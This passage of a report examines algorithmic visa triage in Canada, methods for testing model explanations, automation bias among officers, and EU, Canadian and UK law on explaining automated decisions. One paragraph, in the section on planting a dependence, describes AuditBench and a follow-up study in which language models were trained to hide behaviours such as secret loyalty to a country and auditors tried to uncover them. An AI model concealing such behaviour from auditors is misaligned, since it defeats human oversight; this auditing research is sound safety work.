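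The China model had five rules for Tier 1, which anyone could read in a few minutes, and 159 for Tiers 2 and 3. Those 159 are less readable, since a specialist could find the one that applied to a given file but could hardly keep them all in mind. A tree of yes/no questions with 164 end points needs at least eight questions on its longest route, and Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two.

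The reviewers also endorsed retraining the model every three months. IRCC says its staff control any updates and the system doesn't create or use new rules on its own. If the department follows the three-month cycle, the tree that sorted an application in January may no longer exist in May, and the department can explain the January result only if it kept a dated copy. Retraining could also use the model's own approvals as labels for the next version. Officers review some Tier 1 files in full as a check (10%, according to Tao), which gives the department at least some labels that don't come from the model.

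The published peer review dates from 2018, so it predates the model now in use, which IRCC updated in January 2022. IRCC did not release the review until January 2025. In the public record for its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), IRCC acknowledges that the review doesn't cover everything in the federal directive on automated decisions, which came into force in 2019. The review is therefore better evidence of how IRCC approached the design than of the rules an applicant faces today.

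### Approvals only, and rules that officers don't see

The tree automates only positive findings, so the worst it can do directly is leave an applicant in the slower ordinary process. IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. In 2022 IRCC told a parliamentary committee that the system could assess the eligibility of simple files 87% faster, and gave the example of certain applicants whom Canada had approved for a visit in the past ten years. First-time visitors are less likely to benefit.

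IRCC apparently hides the triage rules from officers so that the rules don't influence them. But as Tao points out, an officer assigned to assess eligibility can infer that the file wasn't in Tier 1.

Hiding the rules from officers also gives up an advantage Rudin sees in readable models. COMPAS, for example, ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to take that into account themselves. A judge who could read the model would know this. A Canadian officer can't make that kind of correction without knowing which facts the tree has already used. For a triage tool, hiding the rules is still probably safer than showing officers a rating as Croydon did, provided somebody else checks what the rules leave out.

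### Official documents and 3,227 Reddit posts

Das and colleagues at the University of Toronto examined whether the official safeguards helped applicants understand the system. They analysed IRCC's impact assessment, a standard government questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. In the assessment, IRCC mentions bias tests, audit trails and logs of officers overriding the system, but repeatedly says that many of these materials aren't public.

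In September 2025 the researchers also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Software sorted the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers read the posts in the three topics specific to visitor visas. They compared what applicants discussed with what the assessment and the peer review covered.

Das and colleagues found three asymmetries. One is about knowledge, since reviewers could understand the tree while applicants had to guess at the criteria. Another is about where people come from. The assessment covers testing for gender bias but has little on nationality or wealth, which applicants often asked about. An Afghan living in Kuwait, for instance, wanted to know how much money to show and whether to apply alone or with family.

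The third mismatch is about time. IRCC rated the system's overall impact as moderate, with "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms. Reddit users compared waits of 270 days or more and described what depended on the answer. One applicant was expecting a baby in November and needed a parent's help, but feared that another refusal would count against the family later.

The sample is small for such broad conclusions. The three topics contained about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160. People who post on Reddit may be unusually worried or have had unusual trouble, and the collection left out deleted posts. Das and colleagues treat the posts as individual accounts, not representative opinion. The posters couldn't see how the tree had sorted their files, so their stories can't show that triage caused a delay or a refusal. But it is clear from the posts that a published impact assessment hadn't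 given these people the information they wanted.

### The department's reply

IRCC responded that officers assess every application fairly "regardless of country of origin", and that its tools are "primarily rules-based" and don't make or alter decisions. Jagannathan reports that it also pointed to its published assessments and said that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. But on its website, IRCC describes tools that make "decisions to approve all or part of the application". A rules-based tool can also use rules derived from machine learning, and the visitor visa tool's rules come partly from it.

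Written reasons and reconsideration cover only the officer's refusal, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the triage. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told Jagannathan that in thousands of refusal files, she had seen officers' notes mention risk indicators only a handful of times. An applicant can ask a court to review the refusal, but may have no evidence to show the court which tier the application was given.

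IRCC could easily give an applicant the rule that sorted their file. Lawyers, policy experts, data analysts and some migration officers already read the rules before IRCC uses them. But a more readable model does not ease the department's worry about fraud, and may add to it, because a short rule is easier to exploit.

An applicant who learned that the rule was "no earlier visit to Canada and savings below a certain amount" would know what the model did with the file, but not why past officers had refused so many people who fitted the rule. Bellissimo Law Group, an immigration law firm, warned Parliament that bias in earlier decisions is particularly troubling because the triage is based on those decisions. In 2022 a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias was a factor in the low approval rates for study permits among French-speaking Africans. Study permits are a different type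 of application, and Jagannathan reports that no comparable independent review has examined whether the newer triage system produces similarly uneven results. A reviewer who wanted to find out would need the old case files as well as the tree.

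## Testing an explanation before relying on it

An office that uses a model too complex to read depends on an explanation method, so somebody has to check that the method works. Usually nobody knows the correct explanation for the office's own model in advance. An auditor therefore first tests the method on a model for which the correct explanation is known.

### Planting a dependence

To build such a model, the auditor adds an irrelevant fact to a copy of the old files, such as whether the form arrived on blue paper, and relabels nearly everyone with blue paper as refused. A model trained on this copy should learn to rely on paper colour. To confirm that it does, the auditor changes only the paper colour in some files and checks that the score changes. The auditor then runs the explanation method, which has failed if paper colour is missing from the top reasons. The auditor also runs the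 method on a model trained without the planted link between blue paper and refusal, where paper colour should get no credit.

Model 1 already provides a check for false alarms. It doesn't use the agent, so an explanation method should assign the agent 0 points. Interventional SHAP does this and passes, while conditional SHAP assigns 14 points and fails.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran an early version of this experiment on images. In one task, they pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained networks to estimate bone age. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays switched the prediction more than 85% of the time. Four attribution methods highlighted the tag when it was present, but they also highlighted it in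 networks that did not rely on it. On photographs of dogs, the highlighting was about as strong in those networks as in networks that did rely on the tag. When the planted signal was a blurred background, all four methods did poorly at revealing it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who weren't warned about planted signals, the defective model's median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people less sure of the model but didn't lead them to reject it. The median fell to 2 only among people who were warned and saw an explanation based on named concepts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some methods may detect even unknown signals. Still, a visa auditor would be safer listing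 the suspected signals beforehand, such as city, agent and nationality, and testing for each.

Newer benchmarks cover tables like the visa office's. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses networks whose weights are set by hand, so their logic is known. One of these networks requires several conditions to hold at once, as Model 1's flag does. On that network, Integrated Gradients had no error, while two ways of estimating Shapley values had mean squared errors of 0.010 and 0.355, so the choice of estimation method mattered a great deal. On networks where one feature cancels another, the better of those two methods had an error of 0.055, lower than the 0.175 for Integrated Gradients.

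The benchmark also revealed a fault in a popular software library. With the library's default settings, the DeepLIFT method had an average error of 62.9 on a network where its error is zero when used correctly. An office could therefore choose a sound method and still get wrong answers from the library.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained networks on invented tables with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome. SHAP gave the irrelevant features 16% of the credit when the outcome depended on a weighted sum, and 50% when it depended largely on products of features. LIME gave them 17% and 63%. These numbers may exaggerate the methods' errors. On the harder tasks, the networks fitted their training records perfectly, including the random errors in the labels, so they may have used some irrelevant features, which a faithful explanation would then have to mention. Testing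 the methods on hand-built networks avoids this ambiguity.

Researchers can train a hidden behaviour into a language model and then test whether an investigator can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to disclose it. An AI agent investigated each model and had up to ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, in which a second model writes many opening texts for the investigated model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well than the best prompting tools, and one of these internal tools reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. The best tool reached 86.6% on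 one group of models but gave little benefit on another, so a method that finds behaviours trained in one way may miss those trained in another.

An attempt to plant a behaviour in a model can fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and kept only the seven that showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. An auditor who skipped this step might blame a method for missing a behaviour that the model barely had.

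### Scrambling the model

An explanation of what a model learned should change when the patterns it learned are destroyed. Suppose the visa office shuffles its 215 refusals at random among the 1,000 files and counts again. Every group's refusal rate will be near 21.5%, and X's score will typically be within 5 or 6 points of that, leaving almost no difference for the city and the previous refusal to explain. If the software still attributes about 29 points to X's city, its explanation doesn't come from the model. The city could still rank first by luck, so the auditor should repeat the shuffle several times and compare the sizes of the shares as well as their order.

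*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a check for methods that highlight parts of a picture. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and also trained networks on shuffled labels. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced the same highlights however many layers were random. The highlights from plain gradients changed, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned.

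Looking at an explanation isn't enough to test it. After researchers randomised much of a network, the Integrated Gradients picture of a bird still looked like a bird, because the outline came from the photograph. But the correlation between the old and new values, with their signs included, had fallen to about zero as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that this check's results depend on the task, and that a form of guided backpropagation passes when each picture contains two objects and only one determines the label. Even when an explanation passes, the check shows only that it depends on the model in some way.

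### Predicting new cases from the explanation

A stricter check is to give someone the explanation without the model, ask them to predict the model's output for altered files, and then run the model on those files. The table shows this check for X, using two explanations from earlier. One is LIME's formula, which starts at 7.5 and adds 25 points for a refusal and 35 for city C. The other is the set of SHAP shares, which a reader might naturally subtract from 70.

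| Altered copy of X's file | Predicted from LIME's formula | Predicted by subtracting SHAP shares | Model 1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No previous refusal | 42.5 | 50.5 | 40 |
| Another city | 32.5 | 41 | 30 |
| Neither | 7.5 | 21.5 | 10 |

With a threshold of 50, LIME's formula gets all three flags right. Subtraction gets one wrong and misses every score by more than 10 points, as expected from the theorem on attributions.

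The auditor also needs to know how well people predict without the explanation, since guessing "not flagged" every time is right for 95% of the office's old files.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools that describe a language model's internal activity help predict how edits to a prompt will change its behaviour. Their software looks for odd behaviour in real conversations, edits the prompt, and counts how often the behaviour recurs. For example, a model described the range of a small program wrongly in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked a second model to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour, with and without the tools. None of the three tools improved the predictions. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned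 both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's descriptions made the connection explicit for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

The same kinds of tools had done well at finding planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour is easier to find because it is foreign to the conversation, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is already in the prompt. Success with planted dependences is therefore weak evidence that a method will explain an ordinary decision. Their test also excluded tools that intervene in the model, because those could come close to running the experiment itself. An auditor with access to the model has no reason to accept that restriction, and a full investigation cost the researchers only one or two dollars.

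For models that use tabular data, how often explanations fail a test varies widely between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations of equally accurate models with the models' behaviour. SHAP failed the paper's faithfulness test 6% of the time on California house prices and 26% on wine quality, while LIME failed it 6% and 20% of the time. Pereira and colleagues found that explanations tended to be less faithful for cases the models got wrong, especially with LIME. They also warn that a test can overrate a method that works in a similar way, for instance if both remove features and measure how the score changes. The auditor should therefore include cases the model got wrong and use at least one test that works differently from the explanation method.

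If a language model turns the numbers in an explanation into a letter, the letter needs its own check. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compared AI-written accounts of SHAP values with the values themselves. Two small models correctly stated whether a feature raised or lowered the score only 71–76% of the time. Another model always ranked the state of an applicant's checking account first in credit cases, regardless of the SHAP values. A reader would probably not notice this error, because the state of a checking account sounds like a sensible basis for a loan decision.

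### Another seed and another baseline

The auditor then generates the explanation again with a different random seed. Rerunning only the explanation software shows how much of the explanation is sampling noise, and retraining the model shows whether an equally accurate model has a different explanation.

Changing the baseline can have an even larger effect. Sarpong and Commey cite a case in which Integrated Gradients compared the same input first with zeros and then with average values, and most features switched between counting for the result and counting against it. They don't consider this a failure as long as the baseline is reported and the explanation isn't presented as the only right answer. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that common tests of explanation methods also depend on a baseline, because they use it to replace the features they remove, and that the choice of baseline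 can change which method appears most faithful. An auditor who reports that a method "scored best" should repeat the test with at least one other baseline.

### Why the auditor needs the model

A provider can produce explanations that hide what a model relies on. The checks above offer little protection if the provider chooses the test cases and reports the results. Auditors therefore need to run the model themselves and confirm that it is the version used on real applicants.

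Readers can't be expected to notice when an explanation is misleading. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with 41 people. Those shown a misleading explanation were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model, although it made the same wrong decisions in both groups.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists 30 disputes over automated welfare decisions by how much access the challengers had. It records that challengers had full access and succeeded in cases about Medicaid in Idaho and the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI, while a challenge in Indiana failed without access. Access may have helped, but a court can also order access because the case is already strong, and Californians got mass account lockouts reversed without access.

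### What explanations do to the people who read them

An explanation can pass every check and still make decisions worse if it persuades an officer to accept a wrong recommendation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Where human review is a legal safeguard, explanations are supposed to reduce this bias.

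Several recent experiments found the opposite or no effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of hard questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. When an explanation was added, they answered 48.8% correctly but were more confident. The sample was small, with the reported statistics implying about 27 people. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations hardly changed accuracy but made people follow the AI more often, and that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

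Screening proposals is closer to screening applicants. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) reports a field experiment in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 ideas for improving global health. Some screeners saw only GPT-4's recommendation, and others also saw its reasons. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, which covers a later analysis of the experiment, the reasons made people especially likely to follow advice to reject an idea, even when that advice was wrong. If visa officers react the same way, explanations would do the most harm to applicants the model wrongly flags.

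Even a positive result may not mean that people got better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased how often people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on following advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and an explanation makes people follow it 5 percentage points more often in every case. Overall accuracy gains 4 points from cases where the model is right and loses 1 from cases where it is wrong, so it rises by 3 points even though people catch fewer errors. An office should therefore report results for right and wrong advice separately.

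AI suggestions can also help caseworkers a great deal. Nava, which built a chatbot for caseworkers who advise people on benefits, describes a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered questions about hypothetical clients, some with AI-generated suggestions. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports an average improvement in accuracy of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) adds that such chatbots help when they are accurate. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of explaining the suggestions.

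In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock policing system, with or without explanations. The explanations had no effect on trust. Officers followed the advice that matched their own judgement, which protects against blind obedience but not against a bias the officer and the model share. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the professionals were as likely to follow an AI designed without regard to fairness as one designed to be fair.

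### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how easily people can check the advice. A caseworker can look up a benefit rule, and the chatbot cites its sources, but nobody can look up whether an applicant will break visa conditions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes over-reliance to the effort of checking, and predicts that people will accept fewer wrong answers when an explanation makes checking easier. An officer told that X's flag depends on a previous refusal can open the old record and see whether it belongs to X, but an explanation such as "Your city contributed 29 points" gives the officer nothing to check in the file.

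The content of the explanation matters too. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people shown one form of AI-written analysis agreed with wrong recommendations less often than people who never saw the recommendations. The tasks were predicting income and reoffending, so explanations can help even where nobody can look up the answer. But an explanation can also lead people to override a model for a poor reason. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study in which an AI used biographies to predict whether someone was a teacher or a professor. People overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted words about the job. Those overrides were no more accurate. An officer who learns that the model uses the city may likewise reject its flags without knowing which are wrong.

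The reader's skill also limits how much an explanation can help. *Man vs Machine*, from the University of Reading, reports that border guards who compared a suspect passport photograph with a trusted live picture detected digitally blended faces with 64.7% accuracy. Face-comparison experts reached 72.6%, and guessing would give 50%. An explanation would have to improve on the guards' low accuracy. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a skin-lesion study of doctors and lay people in which explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

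*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which people acting as lending officers often chose not to learn why an AI considered one borrower riskier than another. Warnings may help a little more than optional explanations. Vicente and Matute (2026) found that people adopted less of an AI's bias when told that AI can err.

An office can test whether explanations help its officers by giving them closed files that contain some deliberately wrong flags. Half of the officers, chosen at random, see the explanations and half don't. If the officers who see explanations reject no more of the wrong flags than the others do, the explanations aren't helping them catch errors, even if the officers like having them.

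### Recording what passed

The auditor's record should make it possible for somebody else to repeat the tests:

1. Split the explanation into separate claims and write down, before testing, what result would refute each one.
2. Note the model version, threshold, baseline, random seed and software version, and whether the auditor ran the model or received results from the provider.
3. Record the result of every test, including failures, and mark claims that nobody has tested.
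4. Remove or reword failed claims, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the explanation software changes.

For X's file, the record might look like this:

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without the previous refusal, the office would not have flagged X | Run the file without it | Passed: score 40, threshold 50 |
| The city contributed 29 points | Recalculate with other baselines and rules | True only for the stated baseline and rule; others give 0 to 40 |
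| The agent did not affect the score | Switch the agent in every combination of refusal and city | Passed for Model 1; would fail for Model 2 |
| The explanation helps officers reject wrong flags | Trial with deliberately wrong flags | Not tested |
| Past officers had good reason to refuse people like X | Review of the old case files | Not tested |

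## What the law requires people to be told

Even an explanation that passes every test helps X only if the office shares it. The law sets a minimum for what the office must tell X, which varies by country and type of decision. X's question had four parts: which inputs moved the score, what change would have altered the decision, why training produced the pattern, and whether using the pattern is justified. Most legal duties to explain don't separate these, so an office has to work out which parts each duty covers.

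### Passenger data and self-learning systems

The leading European judgment on this kind of screening concerns air travel. Under a 2016 EU directive, police units compare passenger name records (PNR), the booking details that airlines hold, with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify unknown suspects. A Belgian rights group challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and the case went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Its judgment, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

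Under paragraph 194, the word "pre-determined" rules out AI in self-learning systems ("machine learning") that are "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. According to paragraph 195, AI is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program matched a particular passenger. That passenger could then lose the right to an effective remedy in court, especially when challenging the match as discriminatory.

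Lawyers disagree about how much paragraph 194 forbids. On the broad reading, police may not use machine learning at all to set or apply the criteria. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, read the judgment roughly this way in *Court ruling on passenger data*, writing that black-box machine-learning algorithms may not assign risk values. This reading has some support in the judgment's sources. As *A Directive altered beyond recognition* points out, the judges referred explicitly to point 228 of the opinion of the Advocate General, a senior legal officer who advises the court before it rules. There, the Advocate General objected to machine learning partly because even its operators find it hard to interpret.

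On the narrow reading, the ban covers only systems that rewrite their own criteria while in use. If the judges had meant all machine learning, they would not have needed to add the words about modifying the process without human review. Gerards, on Verfassungsblog, calls the paragraph ambiguous and thinks it allows learned criteria under very strict conditions. According to a second Verfassungsblog post (2023), the scope of the ban is debatable, but the court clearly insists on meaningful human intervention.

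The difference matters most for a model that an office trains once and then freezes, such as Model 1, whose four numbers stay the same until somebody counts again. Model 1 is allowed on the narrow reading because the office fixed the criteria before applying them to anyone. An office that retrains every three months could also comply if a person reviews each new version before it goes live. Glancing at the accuracy figure would presumably not count as reviewing the criteria and their weights.

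The broad reading forbids Model 1, which is awkward because a clerk could count the same 1,000 files by hand, write down the same four numbers and call them criteria, with the same effect on passengers. The narrow reading is too permissive, because it would allow a frozen neural network with a million weights, and freezing a network doesn't make it understandable. The two paragraphs probably make most sense together, with paragraph 194 excluding models that change themselves and paragraph 195 excluding models whose matches nobody can explain, frozen or not. The judgment doesn't state this outright, so an agency that relies on this interpretation is taking a risk.

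Under paragraph 210, the authorities don't have to reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure, but the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the programs themselves, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. For X, this would mean an outline first ("we compare your travel history and place of residence with earlier results") and the four numbers later, in court.

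The judgment also bears on whether a pattern is justified. Gerards quotes a passage suggesting that criteria should rest on features of people's conduct that the authorities' own findings and experience link to terrorism or serious crime. A correlation alone would hardly meet that standard. The criteria must also take account of facts in the passenger's favour and produce as few false matches as possible. The court noted that human review found at least five out of six automated matches in 2018 and 2019 to be wrong.

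The judgment interprets a directive about air passengers, and visa law doesn't use the word "pre-determined" in the same way. But the right to an effective remedy comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and applies whenever a member state acts under EU law, including when it decides on short-stay visas.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people stronger rights when a computer decides alone. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain safeguards. Article 15 entitles a person subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A visa office would probably argue that these rules don't apply to it because its model only sorts files and an officer decides.

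The credit agency SCHUFA made a similar argument in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*. After failing to get a loan, a German woman asked the agency how it had scored her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the lender can't explain a score it didn't calculate and the agency, which can, wouldn't have to. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. They then sent the case back, and MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* lists what the German court still had to settle, beginning with whether the score had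 played a determining role.

It is hard to tell whether X's flag would pass this test, which concerns how much weight officers give the flag. A refusal rate alone doesn't measure that. Suppose officers refuse 40 of every 50 applicants flagged like X, but refused 35 of every 50 such people before the model existed. Most of the refusals may then have nothing to do with the flag. Giving officers the same closed files with and without the flag would provide better evidence. At Croydon, officers granted visas to nearly half of the red-rated applicants, so a lawyer would have had difficulty arguing that the rating determined the decision.

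X could instead argue that the sorting is itself a significant decision, because it can lead to more suspicion and a longer wait. SCHUFA doesn't rule out this argument, but doesn't endorse it either. If a court rejected both arguments, X would keep the ordinary right to see the personal data the office holds, probably including the score, but might get no explanation of how the model produced it.

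### Procedure, principles and trade secrets

The court has since described what the explanation must contain for people who are entitled to one. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had given her a poor automated rating. According to a CJEU press release, an Austrian court had already found, by final decision, that the firm failed to give her meaningful information. The remaining dispute was about what information the firm had to give her.

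In *C-203/22* (2025), the CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. They must be able to understand which of their data the firm used and how, so that they can contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computing step wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

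An explanation averaged over 25 models doesn't meet the "actually applied" standard, because the visa office used only one of them on X. Nor does a version of SHAP that attributes 14 points to the agent, an input the model never used. The sentence "Without the previous refusal, you would have scored 40" meets the standard easily. But X still wouldn't know from it that the office had used the city, so it probably isn't enough on its own.

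The firm also claimed trade secrets. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in each case. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a procedure behind closed doors. According to datenschutz notizen, Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, and the ruling does not allow such a blanket rule.

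Visa offices invoke fraud prevention more often than trade secrets. The GDPR lets national laws restrict the right of access to protect important public interests, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. An office would therefore need a law that allows the restriction and a reason why giving this applicant an explanation would help fraudsters.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

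The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, can apply even when a computer doesn't make the decision alone. Its Annex III lists "high-risk" uses. In migration and border control, these include assessing the risk that a traveller poses and helping officials examine applications for visas, asylum or residence permits. A tool that does only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk category, so one that only summarises interviews might qualify. The exemption never covers tools that profile people, as X's model does.

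Under Article 86, someone adversely affected by a decision based on the output of such a system can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and other laws may restrict it. For X this could be an improvement on the GDPR, since an officer may have made the final decision. But the explanation it requires is weaker, because an office could describe the model's role correctly ("it selected your file for a closer check") without mentioning the city. Courts will have to decide whether the city is a "main element" of the officer's decision.

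A separate provision requires authorities to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. Outsiders can't easily find this out otherwise. Providers and public authorities must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section closed to the public, so X's lawyer couldn't look the model up.

The start dates are now the main obstacle. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the core rules on high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists migration among the affected fields. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But an office can object that the article classifying systems as high-risk was also postponed, so no system is high-risk yet. X could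 answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The office has the somewhat better argument, since the right depends on a legal category that doesn't yet apply.

Older systems get even more time. If an authority puts a model into service before December 2027, the act doesn't apply to it until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It is unclear from the recitals whether retraining on new files counts as a design change, since it alters every weight but leaves the features and the method alone. In the worst case, X has no usable right under Article 86 until the summer of 2030 and has to rely on the GDPR.

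### ETIAS, where city of residence is a permitted indicator

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require visa-exempt visitors to get permission before they travel. The fee will be €20 and 30 countries will take part, according to *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026). The system will check each application against EU databases, which, according to the *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026), include records of visas, border crossings and convictions. It will also apply "screening rules".

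These rules are an algorithm that compares the application with risk indicators. The founding regulation of 2018 lets an indicator combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and occupation, so an indicator could lawfully include city C. An indicator may not be based solely on age or sex, and it may not be based at all on information that reveals race and certain other characteristics, but a city can be a proxy for those.

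Officials set the indicators, which makes them "pre-determined" in the ordinary sense. The Commission first defines the risks, based partly on statistics about groups with abnormal rates of overstaying, refusal at the border or refusal of a travel authorisation. Using the statistics on refused authorisations could create the same feedback loop as Britain's streaming tool, while the overstaying figures at least record what travellers did.

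A match can't lead to an automatic refusal. It sends the file to a national unit, where an official must assess the risk individually. A refused traveller gets a notice with the legal ground, the country responsible and information on how to appeal. The traveller appeals in that country, under its law. But "you pose an illegal immigration risk" is a sufficient ground on the form, and the regulation doesn't require the notice to name the indicator that matched. The passenger data judgment should help travellers who appeal, because its reasoning about effective remedies would apply equally to an appeal court that can't see the indicators.

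Nobody has received such a notice yet. The information pack gave late 2026 as the launch date, but Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported another postponement in August. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has since told the member states in a letter that ETIAS will start in 2027, though Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!* reports that the Commission hasn't set a date.

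The month ETIAS enters service could affect when any AI in it must comply with the *EU AI Act*. AI components of the large EU border databases listed in *Annex X*, including ETIAS, have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they enter service before 2 August 2027. The screening rules may not count as AI at all, because the act isn't meant for systems that only carry out rules written by people.

### Canada: good instructions and crowded courts

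Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has the most detailed list of what an explanation should contain. The directive covers systems that assist officials or replace them. Since a 2023 revision, an explanation should describe the system's role, the training data and where they came from, the criteria applied to the person's data, the output and how to interpret it, and the justification for the decision, including its principal factors. If the visa office followed this list, it would have to tell X about the old files and the city.

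The directive is an instruction to federal departments and not a statute, so an applicant may not be able to enforce it directly. For a system of moderate impact, it also requires an individual explanation only on request, after a decision that denies something. The immigration department gave its visitor visa triage that rating but maintains that triage never denies anything, so the sorting can remain unexplained.

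Applicants can also have the Federal Court review a refusal, if the court gives permission. Since the Supreme Court's *Vavilov* judgment of 2019, judges have asked whether a decision is reasonable, including whether its reasons are intelligible and justify the result given the facts. Visa officers can meet this standard with a few sentences. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant objected to the officer's use of Chinook, software that displays applications in bulk. The judge found that an officer had made the decision, and considered only whether it was reasonable on the record. In these reviews, judges assess the justification for the refusal and normally don't examine the model.

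The court received about 6,400 immigration filings in 2020 and over 28,000 in 2025. Some lawyers partly blame automation and the stock refusals they attribute to it, which the department disputes. The totals don't show whether the lawyers are right, because the pandemic held down applications in 2020, and filings would also rise if the department refused more people or if more of them could find a lawyer. A better test would compare similar refusals made with and without the tools, counting how many applicants sued and how many of them won. If the lawyers are right, short reasons save officers time partly by shifting work to judges.

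### Britain after the 2025 data act

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 mostly replaced the general prohibition on automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards. An organisation that makes a significant decision without "meaningful human involvement" must give the person information about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, still face tighter limits.

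If an officer reads X's file and makes the decision, that would normally count as meaningful human involvement, so X would get none of these safeguards for the flag. But the act also requires considering how far profiling produced the decision, so if officers simply follow the colours, X could argue that their involvement isn't meaningful. British judges may consider SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet but don't have to follow them, because both were decided after Britain left the EU. The Home Office can also withhold personal data if disclosing it would be likely to prejudice immigration control. The courts have twice required stronger safeguards for this exemption.

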